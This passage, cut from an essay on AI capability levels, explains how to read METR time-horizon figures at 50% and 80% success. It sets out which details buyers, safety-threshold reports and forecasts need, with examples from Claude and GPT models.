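| It is not yet week-level | The interval extends to 55 hours, well past the 40-hour boundary |

The failure rate in the first row follows from the two horizons if 16 hours is used as the estimate of the 50% horizon. An 80% success rate at 4 hours means four successes for every failure, and a 50% rate at 16 hours means one. Task length doubles twice between those points, so on METR's curve each doubling halves the odds of success. At eight hours there are therefore two successes for every failure, which is a failure rate of one in three.

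"Day-level" is still a defensible summary of the time horizon, because even the lower end of the interval is half an hour above the eight-hour boundary.

### What different users can leave out

An 11-row statement defeats much of the purpose of levels, because few customers would read one for every product. Even a short sentence that gives a model, a success rate and a number of hours can need a lot of explanation. AXRP's *47* (2026) is an interview with METR's David Rein about what such a sentence means.

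Most of the statement fits into one sentence: "In May 2026, an early Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% and about 4 hours at 80% on METR's software tasks, without human help." The tester can publish the rest separately. Which parts users can omit depends on their decision.

A level claim for a buyer should state the domain, the harness, the 80% horizon, the permissions and the price. The 50% horizon matters less unless results are quick to check, and the version of the task suite hardly matters. For example, a vendor could advertise an agent that completes four out of five software tasks of up to four hours and asks before changing live data. The buyer should still test the agent on their own work, since Naam found much shorter horizons inside OpenAI and Google than benchmarks suggest.

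A level claim used for a **safety threshold** should report the upper end of the interval, measured with the harness that gets the most out of the model. It can omit the price and current permissions, because a developer can change both after release without changing the model. The 80% horizon is less important here, since someone trying to cause harm may be able to retry until an attempt succeeds. The claim should still state the scoring rule and name anyone who had to approve it. OpenAI's communications and legal team, for example, had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

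A forecast should state the date, the task suite and the success rate, but it can omit permissions, price and human help. GPT-5's measured time horizon rose by 56% when METR changed the task suite, and a forecaster could mistake that rise for progress.

Leaving out the success rate can change whether a forecast appears to have come true. In August 2025, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter replied that the fastest curve in the AI 2027 forecast reached four hours at that success rate by the end of the year, and thought this very unlikely. In December, Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, so the commenter was right. But its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, and anyone who compared that figure with the curve would have wrongly concluded that the forecast had come true.
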